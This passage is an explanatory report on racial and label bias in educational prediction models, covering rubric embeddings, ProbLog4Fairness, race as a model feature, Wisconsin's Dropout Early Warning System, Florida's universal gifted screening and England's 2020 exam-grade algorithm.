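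### Limiting the model to a rubric

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, try to reduce label bias by changing the features a model uses. They studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created biased versions of them. In their main simulation, they raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points each. They then trained models on the biased scores and checked the predictions against the original scores.

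The models had to turn essays, CVs, transcripts and letters of recommendation into numbers. This is usually done with embeddings, in which a general-purpose language model converts each document into a long list of numbers. Similar documents get similar lists, but nobody chooses what each number means. Isley and colleagues compared embeddings with a rubric of 396 items that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, clarity of writing and the strength of a recommendation. A language model scored each application on every item.

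A model that uses text representations can learn a bias against a group even when developers remove group membership from the features. Given one male and one female applicant, such a model could identify the woman 99.6 percent of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, it could still do so 81 percent of the time. With the rubric, the figure was 62 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

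According to the researchers' formula, the bias a model inherits is the bias in the labels multiplied by how strongly the representation reveals the group. At the largest setting, the labels favoured men by 5 points and the text representation revealed gender with a strength of 0.91 out of 1, so the inherited bias is about 4.6 points. If the school had admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, it would have admitted almost no women. Models using the rubric showed almost no bias when the researchers changed only the signs of gender in an application.

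Isley and colleagues also simulated racial bias by raising White applicants' scores and lowering those of all other applicants. Models using text representations again reproduced the bias. These representations contained enough information about race to tell White from non-White applicants 92 percent of the time. Models using the rubric selected applicants with higher original scores, and the racial make-up of the admitted class changed much less as the bias grew.

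The test of racial bias was more limited than the test of gender bias. It covered only U.S. applicants, because race was missing for most of the others, and it combined all non-White applicants into one group. The researchers didn't create versions of each application that differed only in signs of race, so they couldn't directly measure how much race changed a prediction.

In the gender simulation, the rubric-only model predicted the original scores best. The models that used text, with or without the rubric, predicted the biased scores better than the rubric-only model did, so developers who had only the biased scores would have picked the wrong model.

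The rubric method doesn't require knowing how large the bias is. If the features contain no information about race, the model can't subtract 9 points from Black students in particular. If a fifth of students were Black, it would subtract about 1.8 points from everyone, and the ranking would stay the same. But the method assumes that the bias depends on group membership, not on anything in the rubric, and that the rubric covers nearly everything relevant.

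When Isley and colleagues instead simulated a bias in favour of business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the model learned the bias despite the rubric. The rubric included applicants' majors, so the model gave them too much weight. As the bias grew, the students selected using the rubric eventually had lower original scores than those selected using text representations.

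Letters of recommendation supplied 39 of the rubric's items. If teachers wrote weaker letters for Black students, those items would carry the teachers' bias into the model. Isley and colleagues also note that building a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and that they studied only one programme. The original scores may have been biased too, although the gender results were similar when the researchers used students' later grades in quantitative courses as the ground truth instead of those scores.

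### Building the bias into the model

ProbLog4Fairness, the method of Adriaensen and colleagues, requires developers to describe the bias in a short program that gives the probability of each kind of mistake in the labels. For example, a developer might specify that 20 percent of the students in one group who would pass an exam get the label "fail". During training, a neural network estimates each student's real chance of passing, and the program converts it into the chance of a "pass" label. If the network's estimate for a student in that group is 75 percent, the program calculates a 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent, chance of a "pass" label. Training adjusts the network until the converted predictions fit the recorded labels. The district would then use the network's estimate without the conversion.

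The researchers tested this on data about 856 students, including their study time and alcohol consumption. The true label was whether each student had passed an exam. In an earlier study, Lenders and Calders had primed people to be biased against male students, then asked them to predict the exam results from the students' data. The experiment concerned gender, not race, but the data are unusually useful because they include both biased human judgements and the real results.

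Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on the biased judgements and tested them on the real exam results. ProbLog4Fairness was more accurate than the other methods of correcting bias that they tried, and its predictions came close to the real difference in pass rates between male and female students. It was still less accurate than a model trained on the real results. When they tested the models on the biased judgements instead, the other methods appeared better.

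The method depends on knowing the size of the bias. Suppose 60 percent of a group of similar students have a "pass" label. If the developers assume that biased labels hide 20 percent of passes, the network's estimate will be 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75 percent. If they assume 10 percent, it will be 67 percent, and if they assume no bias, it will be 60 percent. All three estimates fit the labels equally well, so the developers can't tell from the labels which is right. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore don't try to estimate both the size of the bias and the students' real chances from biased labels alone.

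The exam experiment used the real results to estimate the size of the bias, but a district with only biased labels wouldn't have those results. More encouragingly, small errors in the assumed bias did little damage in a simulation, although the method worked best when the assumed bias matched the true one.

When developers don't know the size of the bias, Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small sample of students with both biased and true labels. They calculate that 184 students from the affected group whose true label is positive would be enough to estimate the probability of a false negative label to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. That would be too imprecise for a bias of 9 points, because the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 19. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 4,600 students by the same formula, which is conservative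 and may overstate the number needed.

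## Should a model be given the student's race or the teacher's rating?

After choosing a label, a developer must choose the model's features. Two of the most disputed are the student's race and the teacher's rating. In most tests, adding race to a model that already has students' grades hardly changes its overall accuracy. It can still change which students the model selects, and whether that helps Black students depends on whether the school is offering extra help or awarding places. Teachers' ratings probably improve predictions, but they can also introduce racial bias.

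### Accuracy with and without race

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) predicted which students at a large American public university would not return for a second year. One version of their model used 58 features from students' backgrounds and first-term records. The other left out gender, financial need, whether the student was the first in the family to attend college, and whether the student belonged to an "underrepresented minority", meaning any group other than Asian or White.

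The researchers tested both versions on students who entered in 2018. For 14,275 campus students, each version was right 83.9 percent of the time and identified 54.1 percent of the dropouts. For 6,939 online students, the four extra features raised accuracy from 75.6 to 75.8 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy is a weak test here, because about 83 percent of campus students returned and a model that predicted no dropouts would have been right almost as often.

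Yu and colleagues also ranked the campus students by predicted risk. Adding the four features moved minority students down the list by an average of 23 places and other students up by 13. Minority students dropped out more often (16.8 percent against 13.7 percent), so the researchers count this as a small gain in fairness. But a college that offers help to the students at the top of the list would help slightly fewer minority students, even though they are more likely to leave. The effect is tiny in any case, because the two groups moved only 36 places relative to each other, a quarter of one percent of the list.

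Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, tested whether demographic features help once a model has a student's grades or study activity. They used four public datasets, covering engineering students in Colombia, secondary students in Portugal, online students in Britain, and students mostly from Kuwait and Jordan. For the 12,411 Colombian students, the typical error in predicting a final test score was 20.4 points with only demographic features, 14.4 with only earlier test scores, and 14.3 with both. The other datasets gave similar results. None of the four records race, so they can't show what race would add to a model of American students.

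The models gave weight to demographic features even when those features were unnecessary. In the British data, deleting them from a finished model changed the prediction for a third of the students. Cohausz and colleagues see this as a reason to leave such features out from the start. A third is an overestimate of how many predictions that would change, because the researchers didn't refit the model after the deletion, so the weights on the remaining features couldn't adjust.

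Sanchez (2025) studied predictions of first-year college grades and concluded that leaving out race and ethnicity caused no notable bias and might even make the predictions fairer. The report comes from ACT, which sells an admissions test and recommends that colleges use it alongside high school grades.

Adding race to a model can leave its overall performance almost unchanged while greatly changing its errors for one group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) gives an example from models that predict whether patients stay in treatment for opioid addiction. Given one patient who had the outcome being predicted and one who did not, the best model ranked them correctly 68.9 percent of the time with race and 68.8 percent without it. But among Black patients who did not have the outcome, the share for whom the model wrongly predicted it rose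 from 47 to 57 percent when the researchers added race. The same share among White patients fell from 32 to 30 percent.

### At-risk Black students whom a model would miss

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built two models for Virginia's community colleges. One predicted whether a student would get at least a C in a course, and the other whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. The researchers tested the first on about 754,000 course enrolments and the second on about 63,000 students. Neither model used race as an input.

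Suppose a college offered tutoring to the 30 percent of students with the lowest predicted chances of passing a course. In that group, 53.8 percent of White students and 47.2 percent of Black students passed. White students also did better than Black students at nearly every other level of predicted chance. The model therefore overestimated Black students' chances relative to White students'. Some Black students would have missed out on tutoring while White students at lower risk received it.

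To estimate how many Black students the original model would have missed, Bird and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring White student among those selected with the lowest-scoring Black student among those not selected, and repeated this until both groups had the same success rate. When the college helped only the lowest-scoring tenth, the share of Black students selected rose from 14.1 to 17.3 percent. By this measure, the model would have missed about 3 in every 100 Black students.

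This method can find bias where there is none. Suppose a model correctly gives each selected student either a 20 or a 50 percent chance of passing. If 60 of the 100 selected Black students and 40 of the 100 selected White students have the 20 percent chance, the average pass rates will be 32 percent for Black students and 38 percent for White students. The method would start swapping students even though every forecast is right. Comparing students with similar scores shows that at least some of the bias in the course model is real. The evidence is weaker for the degree model. Among the lowest-scoring 30 percent of students, 4.1 percent of White students and 3.4 percent of Black students finished.

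Adding race to the course model reduced the measured bias without lowering the model's overall accuracy. Among students who were alike on the other features, being Black lowered the predicted odds of passing by about a quarter, which turns a 50 percent chance into 43 percent. In the degree model, race had almost no weight, and adding it slightly increased the measured bias. Fitting separate degree models for Black and White students generally increased it more.

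The labels may explain part of this difference. Bird and colleagues treat passing a course as the outcome they care about, but an instructor decides the grade. If instructors mark Black students more harshly than equally good White students, a model with race as a feature will learn to predict the harsher marks. Degree completion depends on money, family and transfers as well as grades, so marking may matter less there. The researchers suggest instead that race stands in for unrecorded influences on course results, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

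Better information about each student might reduce the need to give the model the student's race. The measured bias was more than twice as large among first-term students, who had no college grades yet, as among returning students. Black students were also more likely than White students to have enrolled for only one term. Bird and colleagues therefore suggest adding high school records or student surveys. Training the models on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students did not fix the bias.

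### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024), a study of the 2002 federal survey, seems to find bias in the opposite direction. It used 27 features to predict whether students who had attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. Its models were right about 77 percent of the time. The table shows the errors of one of them, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

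| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates the model expected to fail | Non-graduates the model expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the model is biased against Black and Hispanic students because it more often predicts failure for those who go on to succeed. But this pattern can appear even when the predicted probabilities are accurate for every group. Suppose each student has either an 80 or a 40 percent chance of earning a degree, and a model identifies each student's chance correctly. It predicts success for students with the higher chance and failure for the rest. If 75 percent of White students and 40 percent of Black students have the higher chance, 70 percent of White students and 56 percent of Black students will graduate, which is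 close to the rates in the survey. The model will wrongly predict failure for 14 percent of White graduates and 43 percent of Black graduates.

Bird and colleagues compared the outcomes of students with the same predicted score, while Gándara and colleagues compared the predictions for students with the same outcome. A model can appear to overestimate how well Black students will do when judged by the first comparison, and to underestimate it when judged by the second. Bird and colleagues report this pattern in their own models.

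A college deciding whom to tutor knows the students' scores but not their outcomes, so it needs students with the same score to have the same risk, whatever their race. The error rates are more useful for seeing which students are harmed by the model's mistakes. If a college used the random forest for admissions, it would turn away 19 percent of the Black applicants who would have graduated, compared with 12 percent of the White ones. If it used the same model to decide whom to support, it would overlook 65 percent of the White students who were going to leave without a degree, compared with 33 percent of the Black ones.

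Gándara and colleagues also tried four methods of correcting the bias. Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups hardly helped. Altering the other features so that they revealed less about race worked better, especially for Black students. The most effective method, which built a fairness requirement into the training, narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Most of the methods reduced accuracy by only one or two points.

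The fourth method, which also applies fairness rules during training, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. This is hard to explain, because a fairness rule gives the model no new information about students. Someone should reproduce the result before colleges rely on it. Missing information may be a more basic problem. According to Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, written by two of the same researchers, leaving out local circumstances can further distort predictions for minority students.

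### The case for leaving race out

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, argue that developers should use race to check whether a model is fair, but not to make its predictions. One of their reasons is that an adviser can act on learning that a student keeps missing class, but not on learning that the student is Black. If race and attendance are related, a model that includes both may also give attendance less weight, which makes its explanation of the risk less useful to the adviser.

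Cohausz and colleagues' results support this concern, because their models gave weight to demographic features that the models didn't need. The concern matters less if a model only produces a list of students to contact and staff find out what is wrong by talking to them, because the accuracy of the list is then more important than the explanation.

Baker and colleagues also object that race never changes, so a model that uses it assumes a kind of "demographic destiny". This is too strong, since the forecast still rises when a student's grades and attendance improve, but the objection does apply to the part of the forecast that depends on race. With the weight from the Virginia course model, a record that gives a White student an 80 percent chance gives a Black student about 75 percent. If the college removes whatever was holding Black students back, the model will keep subtracting those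 five points until developers retrain it on newer students.

Biased labels are a more serious problem. Baker and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Wolff and colleagues in which adding race improved predictions of course grades. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged racial group had received lower final grades. Baker and colleagues think the model had learned the instructors' bias. Telling the same instructors that these students are at higher risk would not correct the bias, and might strengthen the low expectations behind it. This is plausible, but the tests of race as a feature didn't measure how staff respond to such warnings.

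Racial categories are also crude. In Seattle, nearly 40 percent of the students whom schools classify as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home. A single weight for race makes the same adjustment for a recent immigrant's child as for a child whose family has lived in the United States for generations. The minority category that Yu and colleagues used is broader still, so their result is weak evidence about Black students in particular. A model that relies heavily on race can also fail White students, for example by predicting that one with poor grades and many absences will do well.

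### The case for including it

Yu and colleagues favour including race even though it barely affected their results. They argue that deliberately leaving it out can amount to a "colorblind" attitude that preserves existing inequality. Baker and colleagues reply that including it could encourage prejudice, if staff conclude that a student is at risk because of their culture and that the school can do nothing. Both arguments depend on how staff would interpret the model, which neither paper tested. A college that leaves race out of its forecasts can still compare the results by race if it keeps recording race.

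A better argument for including race is that leaving it out can put Black students at a disadvantage, as it did in the Virginia course model. The gain from including it probably depends on which other features the model uses. Baker and colleagues cite research by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which race substantially improved predictions of college grades, but they point out that this research used far fewer other features than Yu and colleagues did.

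Other features also remain related to race when race itself is left out. In the Virginia course data, nine of the ten most important features differed on average between Black and White students, and Black students' grade averages were 15 to 20 percent lower. Removing every feature related to race would leave little to predict with.

Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish proxies from features that help to cause the outcome. If the government gives a food benefit to every poor family and to nobody else, receiving it predicts dropping out only because it identifies poor students, so it is a proxy. Poverty may also cause absences, but missing school can itself lead any student to drop out, and schools can try to reduce absences.

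Suspensions are harder to classify. They usually reflect some misbehaviour, but schools suspend Black students more often than White students for the same behaviour. A suspension may also make a student more likely to drop out because it means missing class. Suspensions can therefore be useful for predicting dropout even if they are a misleading measure of conduct.

### What to do with teachers' ratings

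Unlike race, a teacher's rating or forecast is based on knowing the individual student. In the 2002 survey, a teacher's forecast helped predict graduation even among students with similar grades and backgrounds. For prediction, it doesn't matter whether the forecast helped because the teacher knew something extra or because the teacher influenced the result. A model that also had test scores would probably gain less from the teacher's forecast.

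Dropping ratings is the simplest way to keep their bias out of a model. This would probably make predictions worse mostly for new students, since other records contain little information about them, and the Virginia models were already least fair to first-term students. Dropping ratings also doesn't remove teachers' judgement from the data, because grades contain it too.

Averaging several teachers' ratings mainly reduces random error. If four teachers' errors were unrelated, averaging their ratings would halve the typical error. But Papageorge and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.43 between two teachers' errors, and at that correlation, averaging four ratings reduces the typical error by only about 24 percent.

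Averaging does even less to reduce a bias that most of the teachers share. Suppose non-Black teachers estimate a Black student's chances 9 points too low, and Black teachers estimate them correctly. If one of the student's four teachers is Black, the average will still be almost 7 points too low. In a school with no Black teachers, it will be 9 points too low however many teachers the school asks.

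Rubrics address the bias more directly. The racial gap in Quinn's grading experiment almost disappeared when teachers used a rubric, though the rubric may not have been the only reason. A district could replace "effort, from 1 to 5" with questions about how often a student hands in work or asks for help. This would leave less room for stereotypes, but it might lose the teacher's knowledge that a student is about to leave home. Reibel's experiment also showed that a rubric doesn't remove the influence of what teachers have already heard about a student.

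A district could also estimate the bias in its teachers' ratings and subtract it, but it might get the direction wrong. In Zhu's North Carolina data, teachers seemed to underrate Black students, but the gap reversed when Zhu corrected for test error. A district that relied on the uncorrected figure would raise Black students' ratings, which may already have been slightly too high.

Adjusting each teacher's ratings to the same average is easier and doesn't require data on race. It removes the difference between strict and lenient teachers, but not the bias of a teacher who is strict only with Black students. It also wrongly lowers the ratings of a class that is stronger than the others.

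A model may need the student's race to correct a biased teacher's rating, even when the label is accurate, so developers can't always decide about the two features separately. If the label is also a teacher's judgement with the same bias, developers have good reason to drop the ratings.

Written comments create a further problem if a school gives them to a language model. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested six language models on school counselling tasks. Of the 756 combinations of task, demographic group and amount of information, 111 showed a statistically significant bias. Bias against low-income students was the main pattern, particularly when the models had little information. But when a student's description was vague and negative, the models favoured students from every racial group over the comparison student. A teacher's vague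 complaint could affect the advice differently depending on whom it described, so specific evidence seems safer than general remarks for language models as well as for teachers.

### Forecasting risk and estimating potential

A model used to decide who gets help should forecast what will happen if nothing changes. If an unfair instructor makes a Black student more likely to fail, that student needs help, and the forecast should include the extra risk. A model used to award places in an honours programme should estimate what the student could do there. Using the lower forecast for that decision would deny the student a place because of the instructor's unfairness.

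Adding race can therefore help or harm the same student, depending on how the forecast is used. In the Virginia course model, it would lower a Black student's forecast from 50 to 43 percent. That would move the student up the list for tutoring and down the list for an honours programme.

Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They worry most about models used to select or punish students, and less about recommendations that a student is free to ignore. Even recommendations can do harm if they accumulate. If a website keeps ranking certain colleges lower for one group of students, fewer of those students will apply to them, and the model may treat that as evidence that they weren't interested.

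Past records often can't show how well a student could do under different conditions. Suppose one applicant has a 50 percent chance of passing an advanced course without tutoring and a 75 percent chance with it, while another's chances are 60 and 70 percent. If the course includes tutoring, a forecast based on past results without it would wrongly rank the second applicant higher. A school could learn more by awarding some places by lottery among applicants who seem able to benefit, then comparing those who got a place with those who didn't.

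The same problem arises when schools decide whom to help, because the students at highest risk are not always those who would gain most. If coaching raises one student's chance of graduating from 10 to 15 percent and another's from 45 to 65, a school that chooses by risk alone will coach the student who benefits less.

How a model should use a teacher's rating also depends on what the prediction is for. When a school is deciding which students to help, a low rating can be useful even if it is unfair, because a teacher who expects little of a student may give that student less attention. When the school wants to estimate a student's potential, the model should ignore whatever part of the rating's predictive power comes from the teacher's influence on the student. No one has measured that part precisely, which is a reason for schools to rely less on ratings when awarding opportunities.

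The label needs the same attention. The college early warning system in *Fairness Theatre* (2026) counts transferring to another college as a failure, along with withdrawing and failing academically. A college may want to prevent transfers, but a student who moves to a better university has not failed. *Fairness Theatre* acknowledges that every fairness measure it reports depends on this definition.

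### What the law allows

In the United States, using race to award university places is now legally very risky. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. An admissions model that changed an applicant's score because of race would face the same objection.

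The Court did not rule on models that direct tutoring or advice. But Title VI covers more than admissions, and a public college that treats students differently by race must show that the treatment is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Using race as a feature is therefore legally risky, even when it would send more help to Black students. Comparing a model's errors by race is much safer, because it doesn't in itself treat any student differently.

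European Union law distinguishes more explicitly between using race to predict outcomes and using it to check a model. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A directive from 2000 bans direct and indirect racial discrimination in education.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many AI systems used in education as high-risk, including those that decide admissions or assess what level of education a person should receive. It allows their developers to use racial data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data won't do and they follow strict safeguards, such as deleting the data afterwards. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December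 2027. The necessary data may not exist, however. Baker and colleagues note that the law in some countries makes it infeasible to collect data on race systematically, which also makes it hard for anyone there to find out whether a model is biased.

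## What happens when schools change whose judgement counts

Schools that don't want to rely on teachers' judgement alone can add a test, a statistical model or, more recently, a language model. A Florida district placed many more Black and Hispanic children in its gifted programme after it began testing every child. Prediction models have had less encouraging results. Wisconsin's dropout warnings may have raised graduation rates, but the evidence is too imprecise to tell, and England abandoned its exam-grade algorithm within days. No one seems to have measured whether any of these three changes also altered what teachers expected of students, though all of them could have.

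### Testing every child for a gifted programme

In *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, Card and Giuliano (2016) studied a large Florida school district where children needed an IQ of at least 130 to enter the gifted programme, or 116 if they came from low-income families or were still learning English. Most children never took an IQ test. A teacher or parent had to refer a child for testing, usually in first or second grade, and the child then waited for an appointment with a district psychologist. Parents who could afford a private test could avoid this wait.

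In spring 2005 the district began giving all second-graders a nonverbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour. Children who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were in the disadvantaged group, became eligible for a full IQ test. The IQ thresholds stayed the same. Teachers and parents could still refer children, and their views still counted in the final decision.

The table shows the share of third-graders in the gifted programme before and after the change. The last column adjusts for the existing trend. Because so few children were in the programme, a change in the odds is almost the same as a change in the share.

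| Group | 2004–2005 | 2006–2007 | Change in odds, adjusted for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +12% |
| All students | 3.3% | 5.5% | +45% |

The increase for White students could be due to chance. The estimated increase in Black students' odds is statistically significant, but the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 percent to nearly 200 percent.

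The gap between Black and White students narrowed as a ratio but widened slightly in percentage points. White students were more than five times as likely as Black students to be in the programme before the change, and less than three times as likely afterwards, but the difference grew from 4.7 to 4.9 points. For Hispanic students, the difference fell from 3.7 points to 1.9.

Screening probably caused most of the overall increase. In 22 other large Florida districts, the share of gifted third-graders hardly changed on average over the same period. The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010, and by 2011 the gifted share had returned to its 2004–2005 level. Teachers and parents apparently hadn't become better at spotting these children themselves, though the cuts to IQ testing may explain part of the fall.

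### Why had adults missed these children?

Card and Giuliano estimate that 79 percent of the newly identified children came from the disadvantaged group with the lower threshold. In that group, the newly identified children had the same average IQ, about 124, as the children whom adults would have referred anyway, but they scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on the state's reading and math tests. Parents and teachers seem to have overlooked able children whose schoolwork was unremarkable.

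This is good evidence that the referral system missed qualified children, but weaker evidence that teachers were racially biased. Parents also made referrals, and some may not have known that the programme existed. Language mattered too. In the disadvantaged group, 57 percent of children identified as gifted before the screening began had English-speaking parents, compared with 30 percent of those newly identified by the screening.

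Hispanic children made up 24 percent of the disadvantaged students identified as gifted before the screening and 45 percent of those the screening added. For Black children, the figures were 36 and 24 percent, although the difference could be due to chance. So among disadvantaged children, the old system doesn't seem to have missed Black children more often than others. Card and Giuliano still think race or culture may have played a part, because the screening helped Black students much more than White students overall.

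Some qualified children also missed out after the IQ test. In 2006–2007, 6.4 percent of the disadvantaged group had a qualifying IQ score, but only 4.3 percent were in the programme by the end of third grade. About a third of those who qualified were therefore not enrolled, compared with about one in seven among other students. Families may have declined places, or the paperwork may have been slow, but adults' opinions could also affect the final decision.

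The screening test could have changed those opinions. A teacher who had thought a child was bright might have begun to doubt it after seeing an average score, and a high score might have raised a teacher's expectations, as Rosenthal and Jacobson intended with their fictitious test. Card and Giuliano studied who entered the programme, not what teachers expected.

### How Wisconsin scored its students

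Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test scores. The model also used the student's school and demographic attributes. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 40 features, including race, gender and family income.

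DEWS predicted whether a student would graduate from high school on time. Its listed inputs include no teacher ratings or forecasts, so it gave schools a prediction that didn't depend directly on what teachers thought of the student. Staff judgement could still affect the prediction through suspensions.

The model gave each student a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, usually about 3 points. Students whose score plus the margin was below 78.5 got a "high risk" label, which usually meant a score below about 75.5. Those scoring above about 81.5 were "low risk", and the rest were "moderate risk". Counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

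Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students did, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and just under 70 percent of high-risk students. The labels did separate students by risk, but most students labelled "high risk" graduated on time.

The scores were also much too low. The department said that a score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time, but about 80 percent of non-White students with that score graduated. White students graduated at that rate with scores of only about 35. A counsellor who took the scores at face value would have underestimated both groups' chances of graduating, especially those of White students.

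This also affected which students a school would help first. If a school started with the lowest scores, it would reach a White student with a score of 35 before a non-White student with a score of 60, although both had the same risk. White students would come first at every level of risk that Perdomo and colleagues examined. DEWS included race as a feature, so including race in a model doesn't guarantee that a score will mean the same risk for each group. However, the comparison combines all non-White students, so it may not describe Black students accurately.

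### False alarms by race

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students at a Wisconsin high school describe learning about DEWS from Todd Feathers, a reporter who had investigated it. They write that its predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Feathers found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students.

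The three-quarters figure can only refer to predictions that a student would not graduate on time. About 83 percent of students got the low-risk label, and nearly all of them graduated, so most of the system's predictions were right.

The direction of a model's bias can depend on whether we compare students with the same prediction or the same outcome, as with the college models that Bird and colleagues tested. This may explain why the finding about race seems to contradict Perdomo and colleagues, who found that White students did better than non-White students with the same score. The example below uses Wisconsin's graduation rates for 2019–2020, about 75 percent for Black students and 94 percent for White students. The other figures are invented.

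| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled "high risk" | 400 | 50 |
| Labelled "high risk" but graduated | 240 | 35 |
| All graduates | 750 | 940 |
| Share of labelled students who graduated | 60% | 70% |
| Share of graduates who had been labelled | 32% | 4% |

A warning about a Black student is more likely to be right, but a Black student who will graduate is also eight times as likely to get one, which matters if the label itself does harm.

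### Did a warning help students graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels by comparing students just below and just above each cut-off. A student who scored 75.4 is practically identical to one who scored 75.6, but only the first was labelled "high risk". If students just below the cut-off graduated more often, the label had probably brought them extra help. The researchers call this a "self-negating" prophecy, a forecast that makes itself less likely to come true.

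Moving a student from "moderate" to "high" risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Moving a student from "low" to "moderate" raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. So the labels may have helped considerably, had no effect, or done slight harm. The same was true for non-White students and for students from low-income families.

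The estimates apply only to students near the cut-offs, most of whom would have graduated anyway, and not to those with very low scores. They also cover only districts whose staff logged in to the system at least once a year, which doesn't mean that anyone acted on the scores. The state recommended that schools begin with high-risk students, but didn't require it.

Experiments with other early warning systems haven't found large benefits either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use such a system. After a year, the assigned schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to show much about graduation.

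### Warnings about schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions at all. They trained one model on everything known about students and their surroundings, and another only on school and district data, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students whose records they had kept out of training.

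Of the 11 percent of students ranked most at risk by the full model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the school-level model. In a group of about 4,400 students, that difference means the full model identified roughly 300 more who did not graduate on time.

The researchers argue that this advantage would not change the state's graduation rate. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 points, the gain is the same whether the student started at 61 or 68 percent. But help might instead enable a fixed share of the students who would otherwise fail, say one in eight, to graduate. Graduation would then rise by about 4.9 points in the 61 percent group and 4 points in the 68 percent group, and the individual predictions would be worth having. But the students chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier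 to help. Nobody has tested which assumption is right.

School-level predictions work well in Wisconsin because the state is highly segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all students who leave without a diploma. Over two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The researchers warn that the method may not work as well in places with a different geography. It would also overlook struggling students in successful schools.

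If labels affect expectations, a school-level warning has another advantage, because it gives teachers no reason to doubt one student more than another. They could still come to expect less of everyone at a school known to be high-risk.

### Why Wisconsin stopped

The state education department defended DEWS when the investigation appeared. According to PBS Wisconsin, the department said the system used the past to predict the future so that schools could "change course in the present" by directing support to students who might need it. A few months later, the department removed the scores from school dashboards.

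The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told school districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS and a related system on college readiness from October 12, 2023, to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students. The letter didn't mention race or false alarms. As of August 2026, the scores remained unavailable and the department was still evaluating the systems' future.

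We don't know whether DEWS lowered teachers' expectations while it was running. The Markup said the algorithms may have negatively influenced how educators saw students of color, but it didn't measure this. The two students had not heard of DEWS until Feathers contacted them, so any earlier effect on them would have had to come through the staff.

Forecasts continued at their school after the scores were removed. Mia Townsend, one of the two students, writes that a counsellor wouldn't recommend her for advanced courses after a year in which her grades fluctuated. A friend and her parents persuaded her to apply anyway, and she was enjoying both courses she chose. A single story can't show how often counsellors are wrong, but this forecast was based on her grades and would have been just as discouraging without an algorithm.

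### England's exam grades in 2020

England used both teachers' judgement and an algorithm to grade students when the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams in 2020. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject's exam, and for the student's rank among classmates with the same grade.

For large groups of students, the algorithm used only the ranks. It started with the grades that the school's earlier students had earned in the subject, adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in previous exams, and then assigned them in rank order. If the algorithm gave a class of 30 three As, the student ranked fourth got a B, even if the teacher had predicted an A and the class was unusually good. Classes of 15 or fewer were too small for this to work well, so the teacher's predicted grades counted partly or entirely.

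Ofqual did this because teachers' grades were generous overall, and accepting them all would have given far more students top grades than in any earlier year. But the algorithm was unfair to able students at historically weak schools, because it limited their grades according to how other people had done. It also favoured subjects and schools with small classes, where it kept teachers' generous grades. Many of these schools were private.

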